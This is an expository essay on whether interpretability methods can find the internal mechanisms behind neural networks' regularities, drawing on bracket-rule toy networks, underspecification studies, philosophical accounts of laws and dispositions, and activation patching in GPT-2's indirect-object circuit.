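# Whether interpretability can find the internal structures behind a neural network's regularities, and predict when those regularities fail

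## What is being asked, and the terms needed

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them little by little until the network gives the wanted outputs on a collection of examples. The trained network usually behaves in regular ways. For example, it may add correctly, close the brackets it has opened, or refuse certain requests. In the field of interpretability, researchers look inside trained networks for whatever produces these regularities, partly because a record of correct answers, however long, can fit several different rules.

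Brackets make a good example. Suppose two networks have the job of accepting or rejecting strings of round brackets. One follows a counting rule and accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The other follows a nesting rule, which also requires that no bracket closes before its partner has opened. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a study of 270 small networks trained on such strings, state the difference exactly. Write o(j) for the number of opening brackets among the first j characters and c(j) for the number of closing ones. For a string of length n, the counting rule requires o(n) = c(n). The nesting rule requires that too, and it requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j along the way. Here are four invented strings:

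| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | accept | accept | yes |
| `((()` | reject | reject | yes |
| `())(` | accept | reject | no |
| `)()(` | accept | reject | no |

If the training data contain only strings like those in the top two rows, both networks can score 100%, so we can't distinguish them by their scores. *Patterning* (2026) uses this design. Its training set leaves out every string that has equal counts in a wrong order, so each remaining string satisfies both rules or neither. Other rules can fit the training data too. For example, a network that checks nesting in strings of up to forty characters and only counts in longer ones would also pass if no training string is longer than forty.

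### Inside a network

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words; here, single brackets), holds a list of numbers for each token's position, and passes these lists through a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next.

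Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For each position being updated, a head assigns a share to every position it can draw on, with the shares adding up to one, and brings back a mixture of information from those positions in those proportions. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large shares. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

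Neither component overwrites anything. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which later layers then read. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the stream after two layers is

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the initial encoding of the tokens, and a and m are what the attention heads and the MLP of each layer have added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Interpretability researchers lean on this fact heavily, because a sum lets them subtract one component's contribution, or swap it for another, and watch what happens to the output. The terms do depend on one another, though. Layer 2 computes a₂ from a stream that already contains a₁ and m₁, so deleting a₁ changes a₂ as well.

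Both bracket rules are easy to build by hand from these parts. Each opening bracket has the value +1 and each closing bracket −1. A first-layer head attends evenly to position j and every position before it, so it computes the average value so far, (o(j) − c(j))/j. At the last position, this average is zero exactly when the counts match, so a network that accepts on zero follows the counting rule. For the nesting rule, an MLP marks each position where the average is negative, and a second-layer head signals at the last position whether any position was marked. The network accepts if the final average is zero and no position was marked.

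Among strings of the kind the network trained on, every one that should be rejected has unequal counts, so the final average alone is enough to identify it. A researcher could therefore delete the flags and the second-layer head, the parts that make this a nesting network, and the network would still score 100% on these strings.

### Three questions

Discussions of interpretability often run together three questions that this toy case pulls apart.

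The question is whether the regularity has an internal basis, meaning an organised part of the network, or a pattern in its activations, that produces the right answer across many inputs. The basis must be smaller than the whole network, since the weights as a whole trivially produce the outputs. A patchwork of separate tricks that happen to agree does not count. Philosophers ask the same question about dispositions such as fragility, and they call the underlying property the "basis". The two handmade networks have an internal basis by construction.

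Can present methods identify that basis? It could exist without anyone being able to find it. Someone who deleted parts of both networks and tested them only on familiar strings would have concluded that both count, which is wrong for one of them. Trained networks are harder to analyse because there is no blueprint to check the description against. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others, which makes it hard to tell whether the part it found is enough to produce the behaviour.

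Identifying the basis of a regularity can show when the regularity will fail. Anyone with the full design of the counting network, for example, can work out that it will accept `())(`. The inference is less secure for trained networks. Barez and colleagues warn that identifying a mechanism, even one that has passed causal tests, does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, and that an intervention that works in one model may not work in another. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, complain that most work on circuits (subsets of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carry out a task) examines a single model, often only one saved snapshot of it. Typically nobody knows whether the same circuit exists in a larger model, or in one that started from different random weights. A correct description of one network may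 therefore give little guidance about another.

The answers can come in almost any combination. A regularity may have an internal basis that nobody can find with current tools. Researchers may find the basis and still not know when the regularity will fail. And someone could conceivably predict a network's failures well without identifying what causes them, as sailors predicted tides long before there was a theory of gravity.

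### Familiar inputs and new ones

Describing when a regularity fails requires saying which inputs count as new, and that takes a few terms from training. Training loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples, and training consists of lowering it. Weight decay is an optional setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so weights stay large only if they reduce the loss enough to offset the pull. Li and colleagues found that weight decay shifts which bracket rule a network learns, and that the direction of the shift depends on how many layers the network has. The random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

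Developers also set some examples aside as a test set. *Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan) explains that if the test examples are a random sample from the same source as the training examples, and nobody used them to choose the network, then the test score is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future examples from that source. Statistical learning theory offers no guarantee for examples from a different source. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs from a systematically different source are called out-of-distribution. An in-distribution input can still be one that was not in the training data.

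Models with similar test scores can perform very differently on other data. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports on 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top. On held-back examples from the same source as the training data, their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. The copies were also tested on sentence pairs where shared vocabulary is a misleading guide. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would have given 50%. The training set was ordinary English,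 not designed to leave the rule open as the bracket data is.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on familiar data held back from training. They varied arbitrary choices such as the seed, then ran the networks on inputs designed to test one specific expectation. The networks behaved differently from one another in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Watching training more closely doesn't necessarily reveal such differences. In the experiments of *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), loss and accuracy on familiar data were steady during training and consistent across seeds, but under some seeds accuracy on new inputs swung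 back and forth within a single run.

Grote and colleagues ask whether the distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs still means anything for a model trained on much of the internet, since it is unclear what would fall outside. Their worry is fair, and for such models the phrase "out of distribution" conveys very little on its own. The distinction is still usable if inputs are called familiar or new relative to a stated collection, which may be the training data or only the set of inputs on which researchers studied a mechanism. Researchers can make the second comparison even when nobody can say what the training data contained.

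### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in some other setting that matters. Grote and colleagues describe a well-known classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous.

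D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the kind of failure seen with the ink from the kind seen with the brackets. The ink recorded a doctor's judgement, possibly based on things that the photograph doesn't show, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse on familiar images. Training therefore favours using the ink, and retraining with a new seed should reproduce the defect. The bracket data fit counting and nesting equally well, so a network with the better rule would score the same, and which rule it learns can depend on the seed. A flaw that appears in every retrained copy of a network therefore suggests a problem in the data, while a flaw that appears in only some copies suggests that the data didn't determine which rule the network would learn.

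Language models also pick up cues, such as sentence patterns. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained several sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on simple facts, with each subject area written in its own sentence pattern (a fixed sequence of parts of speech). The largest version then completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern. Accuracy was still 93% after key words were replaced with antonyms, which should have ruined the question. Moving the same facts into the sentence pattern of another subject area cut accuracy to 40%. In one of the paper's examples, the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still gets the answer "France".

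That example makes the thesis look somewhat stronger than it is. The largest version got only 13% right when the usual patterns were filled with random words, so scrambled meaning does usually make these models fail. The training sentences were also deliberately neutral, like "X is related to Y", so the pattern was almost the only clue to which fact to supply. The experiment is good evidence that language models can come to depend on sentence shape, but weaker evidence of how often they do. Tests without this special training gave mixed results. On a sentiment task with synonyms swapped in, OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% to 48% when the pattern came from elsewhere, while Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored only 33% either way.

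"Spurious" here describes the cue's connection to the right answer; the structure inside the network is just as real. A snow detector is as good an internal basis as a wolf detector, and it may be easier to find, but the regularity it supports fails when there is no snow.

### Four views

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about where to look. On the mechanisms view, set out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) and close to the narrow definition of the field in *Mechanistic?* (2024), explaining a regularity means identifying the parts that cause it, what each one does and how they fit together. On the representations view, the units of explanation are patterns in the activations, often directions in the space of possible activations, and the task is to find out what information they carry and whether the network uses it. Li and colleagues defend prediction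 without mechanism, the view that internals can reveal which rule a network follows, and so what it will do on new inputs, even if those internals don't carry out the rule. The behaviour-first view starts from careful tests of what a network does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that such tests both identify the phenomenon to explain and limit the mechanisms that could produce it.

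## Philosophical accounts of laws and dispositions

The claim that a network follows the nesting rule covers strings nobody has tried, as well as the answers the network has already given. Philosophers of science have long studied this difference between a pattern that merely holds and one that holds for a reason, usually in work on laws of nature.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* illustrates the difference between a law and an accidental regularity with two sentences: all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter, and all uranium spheres are less than a mile in diameter. Both are presumably true of the whole universe, past and future, so a complete list of spheres would not show the difference. The uranium sentence is arguably a law because a far smaller sphere would already exceed uranium's critical mass, the amount at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains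 itself. The gold sentence is true only because no gold sphere that large happens to exist.

### What makes a regularity a law

David Lewis tried to draw the distinction without positing anything beyond the regularities. His account considers the many ways of organising true statements about the world into axioms and their logical consequences. A good system is both simple and strong, meaning informative, but these virtues compete. A system with every truth as an axiom is very strong but not at all simple, while one whose only axiom is 2 + 2 = 4 is simple but almost uninformative. For Lewis, the laws are the generalisations that belong to every true system with the best balance of simplicity and strength. The uranium sentence qualifies because quantum theory and some facts about uranium plausibly entail it. The gold sentence would need its own axiom, which would add very little information.

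A law in this sense summarises what happens and does not bring it about. Some critics object that simplicity depends on human interests and on the language in which people write the axioms. Tim Maudlin and John Roberts raise a more specific objection about the planets of the solar system, which orbit in nearly the same plane because of how the solar system started out. Adding this fact to a true system of axioms would make the axioms considerably stronger and only slightly less simple, so Lewis seems committed to calling the fact a law. His account also has no obvious way to include generalisations with exceptions. Schrenk, in *A Theory for Special Science Laws*, tries to modify the competition between systems so that such generalisations can count as laws.

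David Armstrong thought that a law had to be more than a regularity. In *Laws of nature as relations between universals* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, he rejects the suggestion that each individual F necessitates its own G, because the law would still be only a collection of instances, with no reason to expect the next F to behave like the earlier ones. He instead locates the necessity in universals, which are properties that many things can share. It is a law that Fs are Gs when being F stands in a relation of necessitation to being G, written N(F,G). This relation guarantees that all Fs are Gs, but all Fs could be Gs without it.

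Tooley (1977), in *The Nature of Laws*, also holds that relations among universals make law statements true. The encyclopedia retells his thought experiment in which there are ten kinds of fundamental particle, and so fifty-five kinds of two-particle interaction. Physicists have found laws for fifty-four of them, but the remaining pair, X and Y, never meet in the history of the universe. It seems there could still be a law about what would happen if they did, though nothing that ever happens determines what that law is. Followers of Lewis reply that this assumes what it should prove, that laws govern events and don't just summarise them. With a neural network, a researcher can test a kind of string that has never come up by giving the network one.

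Lewis objected to Armstrong that nobody had explained how N could guarantee anything. Calling the relation "necessitation" doesn't give it that power, he wrote, "any more than one can have mighty biceps just by being called 'Armstrong'". Armstrong later answered that N is the causal relation, which holds between types of event as well as between individual events. The encyclopedia notes that questions remain about how one relation can hold between both.

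Bird (2005), in *The Dispositionalist Conception of Laws*, gets the necessity from what properties are. On his view, to have a property such as inertial mass just is to be disposed to respond in a particular way, in this case by accelerating when a force acts. Let D be the disposition, S its stimulus and M the response. Bird begins with the idea, which he later corrects, that

Dx ↔ (Sx □→ Mx)

An object has a disposition D exactly when it would give the response M if it underwent the stimulus S. It follows that anything that has D and undergoes S gives M. This is a universal generalisation, and so a candidate for a law. Uranium-235 has dispositions that would make a ten-tonne sphere of it explode, so no such sphere lasts, whereas gold has no dispositions that rule out a large sphere.

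On this account the laws could not have been otherwise, since a property that led to different behaviour would be a different property. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. Bird also rejects the objection that some laws don't look like responses to a stimulus. Conservation of energy, for example, constrains every interaction without being any particular thing's reaction to anything.

### Nomological machines

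Nancy Cartwright thinks that laws are much rarer than these accounts suggest, and that they hold only where something produces them. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of her book *The Dappled World*, she calls this producer a nomological machine ("nomological" means "having to do with laws"). It consists of components with stable enough capacities, in a fixed enough arrangement and a stable enough environment, to produce regular behaviour when it runs repeatedly. Scientists write down this regular behaviour as a law. A capacity is what a thing can contribute, and the same capacity can contribute to very different results in different arrangements.

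Her main example is the solar system. Johannes Kepler found that Mars moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton identified the machine: a sun of mass M and a planet of mass m, a distance r apart, with an attraction between them of

F = −GmM/r²

where G is a constant and the minus sign means that the force points towards the sun. The ellipse and the force determine each other, and the modern version of the proof is short. For a planet at angle φ around the sun, with angular momentum l, mechanics gives

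F = −(l²/mr²) · (d²(1/r)/dφ² + 1/r)

An ellipse with the sun at a focus satisfies 1/r = c(1 + e cos φ), where e measures how elongated it is and c is a constant. Differentiating 1/r twice gives −ce cos φ. Adding 1/r cancels the cosine and leaves c, so F = −(l²c/m)/r², which is an inverse-square attraction. Newton also proved the converse, that an inverse-square attraction can produce the elliptical orbit.

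The proof assumes that nothing else pulls on the planet, which Cartwright calls a shielding condition. The solar system meets this condition only approximately because the other planets pull too, so real orbits deviate from Kepler's ellipses.

Cartwright uses the discovery of Neptune to argue for her view over its rivals. Uranus did not move as astronomers had calculated, and they found that another planet was disturbing it. The physicist Richard Feynman took this to show how powerful a correct law is, since confidence in the law of gravitation led astronomers to the new planet. According to Cartwright, the astronomers' mistake was to leave a component out of their description of the machine. She adds that the law of gravitation gives the force between two masses, rather than describing a regularity in how bodies move. How the masses then move depends on everything else in the arrangement.

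Feynman is still right that astronomers had to trust the law to look for a planet at all. But Cartwright is also right that nobody can predict an orbit from the law without first listing the bodies involved.

### Other things being equal

Most generalisations outside fundamental physics hold only *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". "Other things being equal, aspirin cures headaches" can be read as saying only that aspirin cures headaches except when it doesn't, which is trivially true. Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, argue that for such a law to be true, the clause must at least tie the regularity to a working nomological machine of the right kind and exclude disturbances large enough to disrupt the result.

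Pressing a lever browns bread if the lever belongs to a working toaster, but not if it belongs to a toilet cistern or if someone has smashed the toaster with a hammer. In those two cases, the machine that would brown the bread is missing or broken. Disturbances can also change the result when the machine is working properly. Pemberton and Cartwright imagine a machine that throws cricket balls over the boundary for catching practice. Wind alters each throw a little, and occasionally a ball hits a woodpigeon and falls short.

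Scientists can treat a disturbance in two ways. They can exclude it, for example by adding to Kepler's first law the condition that no other planets interfere. Or they can redefine the machine to include it, adding the other planets and perhaps some comets. The bigger machine predicts more accurately, but it is more complicated and found in fewer places.

An aid programme in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, gave mothers money and taught them about child nutrition, and malnutrition fell markedly. The same programme failed in Bangladesh. Pemberton and Cartwright argue that it failed because mothers there did not control what the family ate, since mothers-in-law managed the money and men did the shopping. A randomised trial can establish that a programme caused an improvement where the trial ran, but they argue that it gives no basis for predicting where else the programme will work without knowledge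 of the machine behind the improvement.

They say this is only a necessary condition. They do not claim to have listed everything a ceteris paribus clause must contain, and they expect other accounts to add to theirs.

Even the necessary condition could be empty. If "the machine is operating successfully" just means "the regularity is holding", the clause means only that the law holds except when it doesn't. Avoiding this requires a description of the machine that doesn't mention the regularity. Pemberton and Cartwright's best examples meet this requirement. The Romans knew that malaria was common near swamps and blamed bad air. The real machine is an infected mosquito biting a person. From this description, but not from the regularity alone, we can predict that mosquito nets should help and that spraying a swamp should help only if the spray disrupts the mosquitoes.

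### Invariance under intervention

Pemberton and Cartwright list the philosopher James Woodward among those who would give up on ceteris paribus laws altogether. He offers invariance in their place. Suppose a formula describes how Y depends on X. An intervention on X is a change to X from outside that could affect Y only through X. The formula is invariant if it would still hold under at least some such interventions.

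A falling barometer usually precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one, so that generalisation fails under intervention. By contrast, hanging a weight on a spring stretches it in proportion to the weight, until the weight is so large that the spring deforms. Woodward considers the spring rule explanatory even though it breaks down, because within its range people can use it to work out what would happen if they changed the weight. Invariance is therefore a matter of degree, since generalisations differ in the range over which they hold.

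Much interpretability research fits Woodward's account of explanation well, since swapping one component's contribution for another is an intervention on an internal value. On his account, one can also explain something without a full list of its parts.

The aid programme's intervention, giving mothers money and advice, had a real effect in Tamil Nadu, but the results there did not show that it would fail in Bangladesh. Woodward could reply that his framework can represent Pemberton and Cartwright's machine, because the relations between who holds the money, who shops and what the child eats are themselves open to intervention. That seems correct, and it narrows the disagreement. Both sides would then agree that testing only the overall effect, however rigorously, does not establish the conditions under which it holds.

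### Finks and masks

Dispositions are useful here because a thing can have one without ever showing it. A glass that nobody drops is still fragile. The obvious definition of a disposition is the simple conditional analysis, which Bird started from and most philosophers now think is false. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus exactly when it would give the response if it underwent the stimulus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions*, Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted it.

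C. B. Martin found the first counterexamples in 1957. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. If the wire is connected to a device that cuts the current as soon as anything touches it, the wire is live until then but would not conduct if touched. Martin's device is a fink, meaning that it removes the disposition when the stimulus arrives. Fuses work this way. A fink can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live at the moment of contact.

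Lewis (1997) argues in *Finkish Dispositions* that the device can work without acting instantly, because many responses take time. Any delay leaves the wire live for a moment while the conductor is touching it, so some current flows. But if the response in question is a flow of current large enough and long enough to electrocute someone, a fast circuit-breaker can stop that process partway through.

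In Mark Johnston's counterexample, the object keeps its disposition. A fragile cup in thick packing material would not shatter if someone dropped it, but it is still just as fragile. The packing masks the fragility. Bird's "antidotes" work similarly, since a poison can stay poisonous in the stomach of someone who has taken an antidote. Johnston also described a mimic, a sturdy gold chalice that would shatter if dropped, but only because a hostile angel would make it shatter.

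| Case | Has the disposition beforehand? | The thing's own basis when the stimulus arrives | Response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fragile glass | yes | stays | yes |
| Live wire with a fink | yes | disappears | no |
| Dead wire with a reverse fink | no | appears | yes |
| Fragile cup in packing | yes | stays | no |
| Chalice with an angel | no | absent throughout | yes |

Someone who sees only the last column can't distinguish a fink, a mask and a thing that never had the disposition. In Bird's example, a patient survives arsenic with either of two antidotes, but the antidotes work by different chemistry. One changes the patient's body, which masks the poison. The other is a fink because it reacts with the arsenic and makes it harmless, so the arsenic itself loses its disposition.

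Adding "under normal conditions" does not save the simple analysis, because packing a fragile cup is normal, as the encyclopedia's entry points out. If the extra words just mean "ceteris paribus", the analysis runs into the emptiness problem again.

### Lewis's repair

According to Lewis, a glass breaks because something strikes it and because the glass has some property, perhaps a feature of its atomic structure. That property is the causal basis of the glass's fragility. Different fragile things can have different bases.

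He requires B to be an intrinsic property, one that belongs to the thing itself and not to its surroundings. In his example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a brother who is strong and willing to fight. People who bother Willie get hurt, but the disposition responsible is the brother's. The requirement also applies to a glass that a sorcerer would make unbreakable the instant something struck it. The glass is intrinsically the same as the others from its production line, so it is as fragile as they are.

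In Lewis's first version, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for as long as the process leading to r takes, x would give r. The condition that x keeps B is central because a finkish glass has B but would lose it on being struck.

This version lets in irrelevant properties. Suppose a glass isn't fragile but would become fragile if struck. It would break while keeping its colour, so its colour would count as a basis for fragility. Lewis therefore adds that s and having B must together *cause* the response.

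Even that is too generous. Suppose that breaking needs two properties, B and B′, and the glass has only B. If a blow would add B′ in time, the glass would break, and B would be one of the causes. Yet the glass wasn't fragile before the blow. Lewis's last change is to require a cause that is complete as far as x's own properties go. The finished analysis comes to this:

An object x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s exactly when x has at t some intrinsic property B that meets the following condition. For some later time t′, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together cause x to give r, without any other intrinsic property of x being needed to complete the cause.

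The test for whether the glass would break has to hold the basis fixed and let the rest of the glass respond. Lewis points out that a simpler test, which holds everything about the glass fixed, fixes too much. A glass that stayed exactly as it was could not bend or vibrate, so it wouldn't break whatever hit it.

The analysis handles Martin's wires and Johnston's chalice, but not the packed cup, which keeps its basis throughout and still doesn't break. Lewis suspected that the problem lay in how we specify the disposition. We can say that a poison is disposed to kill when swallowed and that antidotes mask this, or we can build the exception into the stimulus and say that it is disposed to kill when swallowed without an antidote. But the encyclopedia seems right to reply that the objection holds whatever "poison" means. If a substance has the plain disposition to kill when swallowed, an antidote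 blocks that disposition without changing the substance, and the analysis wrongly implies that the disposition is gone.

Philosophers have not agreed on how to solve this problem. Busck Gundersen (2017) concludes that none of the available strategies protects Lewis's analysis from counterexamples involving masks and mimics. *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) offers a reformulation intended to avoid both masks and finks. Michael Fara abandons conditionals and proposes that a thing has a disposition if some intrinsic property of it explains why it *habitually* gives the response. Habitual claims allow exceptions, so "John walks to school" can be true even if he takes the car when it rains.

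Bird uses the counterexamples to explain why ceteris paribus laws have exceptions. If dispositions produce laws, and finks and masks can stop a disposition from showing, then we should expect some laws to hold only when finks and masks are absent. Many laws are like this. For example, arsenic makes people who swallow it ill unless they have taken an antidote or built up a tolerance. For Bird, the exceptions to a ceteris paribus law are cases in which something blocks or removes the underlying disposition.

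### Whether every disposition needs a basis

Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued that every disposition has a causal basis. Roughly, if the world is deterministic and a fragile glass breaks when struck, something must have been causally sufficient for the breaking, and this will include the basis. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the argument fails to show this because determinism guarantees a sufficient cause, but that cause need not be a property of the glass. Jan Hauska's *In defence of causal bases* (2008) defends the conclusion that all dispositions have bases.

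Armstrong also held that the basis of a disposition must be categorical, meaning that it is not itself a disposition. Suppose a rubber band has stretched whenever anyone has pulled it. Armstrong thought that only an underlying categorical property, necessarily connected with elasticity, could justify the belief that the band is elastic now, when nobody is pulling it. D. H. Mellor replied that this is the ordinary problem of induction, and that people need no special metaphysics to believe that objects keep their shape when nobody is looking. Martin rejected the division between categorical and dispositional properties and held that every property is both dispositional and qualitative. Lewis avoided the term "categorical basis" so as not to take sides.

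For neural networks, much of this dispute doesn't need to be settled. The weights as a whole are always a basis, and the smaller basis that researchers are looking for doesn't have to be categorical. When researchers cite an attention head in an explanation, they usually describe what the head does when certain tokens appear, which is another disposition. They explain the behaviour of the whole by what its parts are disposed to do, just as Newton explained an orbit by the capacity of masses to attract each other.

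### From machines to networks

Several philosophers have applied mechanistic explanation, the search for organised parts that together produce a phenomenon, to neural networks, including Marcin Rabiza and, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and adapts a well-known argument for scientific realism. Realists hold that the predictive success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a trained network, like a scientific theory, is a compact product of data that accurately predicts new cases. They conclude that we have good reason to think its internal structure represents things in the world.

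The argument is weak unless the predictions are novel. In McCoy, Min and Linzen's study, a hundred copies of BERT all did well on familiar data but had not learned the same thing. The skin-lesion network that relied on surgical ink represented something in the world, but not what its developers wanted.

Applications of nomological machines to neural networks are harder to find. *The laws of nature and the problems of modern cosmology* (2023) applies the idea in a distant field, interpreting the standard cosmological model as a nomological machine. The mapping in the following table is therefore an inference from Cartwright's definition, not an established position. Pemberton and Cartwright support one step of it by telling readers familiar with the literature on mechanisms that they can substitute "mechanism" for "nomological machine" for the purposes of their paper. The table's examples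 come from the handmade nesting network.

| In accounts of laws | In a neural network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Regularity in behaviour | It accepts a string only if the brackets nest properly |
| Nomological machine | Mechanism | The averaging head, the MLP that marks negative averages and the head that reports the marks |
| Operating conditions | Range of inputs | Strings short enough for the arithmetic to tell a small average from zero |
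| Disturbance | Competing component | Another head whose output cancels the report |

The mapping separates two failures that look the same from outside. Suppose researchers believe a network checks whether brackets are properly nested, but it accepts `())(`. The network may only have been counting brackets all along, in which case it is working as it always has and the researchers had the wrong law. Or it may have all the parts for checking nesting, but another head cancels their output, as packing keeps a fragile cup from breaking. (The packing is outside the cup, though, and philosophers disagree about whether such a mask can be inside the object.) Retraining might be the right response to a counting network, while removing the interfering head might be enough to fix a nesting network.

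Researchers partly choose where to draw the boundary of the machine. A small circuit is like Kepler's sun and single planet, in that anything outside it may disturb it. Adding the network's other components to the circuit improves predictions but complicates the explanation, and if all of them are added, the circuit is the whole network. A circuit found in one model may also be missing from the next, which parallels the aid programme example.

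The analogy is weakest on how the parts combine. Physicists can calculate each planet's pull separately and add the results. The residual stream is also a sum, but its terms depend on one another. Cartwright's example from economics is closer. The price of a good depends on supply and demand at once, and economists have trouble estimating either curve because neither mechanism ever works alone. Interpretability researchers can switch a component off, which economists can't do with demand. But the remaining components then receive inputs they would not receive in the intact network, so they may behave differently.

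## The case for mechanisms: locating components by intervention

On the mechanisms view, a network succeeds on inputs it has never seen because training has produced a mechanism in it, which researchers can find by changing parts of the network and observing how the output changes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong version of this view as a common assumption: a model generalises on a task if and only if it has acquired a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task. If this assumption holds, every model that generalises contains such a mechanism, and finding one in a model is a reason to expect the model to keep succeeding.

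Both halves of the assumption have exceptions. A patchwork of tricks may happen to work on many new inputs, and a correct mechanism doesn't help if another component cancels its output. But searching for mechanisms would be worthwhile even if the assumption were only mostly true.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi clarify what counts as finding the mechanism by distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match what the network computes, layer by layer. On familiar strings, the counting rule is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the handmade nesting network, because it leaves out the step that marks negative averages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks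 memorise answers or rely on bundles of faulty heuristics, and they call it a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of those that do generalise.

### Removing and swapping parts

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the most common methods. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. Interchange ablation, also called resample ablation or activation patching, sets it to its value on one other input.

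Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output. If the output is usually around 5, later components may have come to depend on that value, and a sudden zero disturbs them in ways unrelated to the task. Replacing the output with its average over a collection of inputs avoids most of this disturbance, because it removes only what varies across the collection.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores the activation of one component. She then runs it on the second prompt with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" and not "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, the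 importance of a set of components S on an input x is

s(x) = M(x) − M(x with S ← h)

where M is a score for the model's output, such as how strongly it favours the right answer, and h is the substituted activation.

Cirillo and colleagues took a transformer that classifies sounds and ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the first-layer MLP's activation with the one it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model changed its answer. Patching the MLP in the second or third layer changed the answer too. A successful patch therefore shows that information relevant to the answer passes through a place, but not that the network works out the answer there.

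### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used these methods to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

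Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy for the same model on this task, so it evidently scores success differently or uses different prompts.

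For their ablations, Wang and colleagues averaged activations over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". A name occurs twice in every original prompt, so an average over those prompts would still have carried the information that a name is repeated.

They then worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that affect it directly. Path patching replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes through the network, so here the other heads still received the original. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) raised the logit difference the most. At the last word of the prompt, these heads attend mainly to "Mary". To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the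 five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Path patching identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When these heads received activations from the three-name prompts, the name movers shifted their attention towards "John". So the four heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They pass on both the name and its position in the sentence, but position matters more. Two further groups of heads supply the position. Changing the position information in the output of these two groups lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the four heads did. Changing the names but keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

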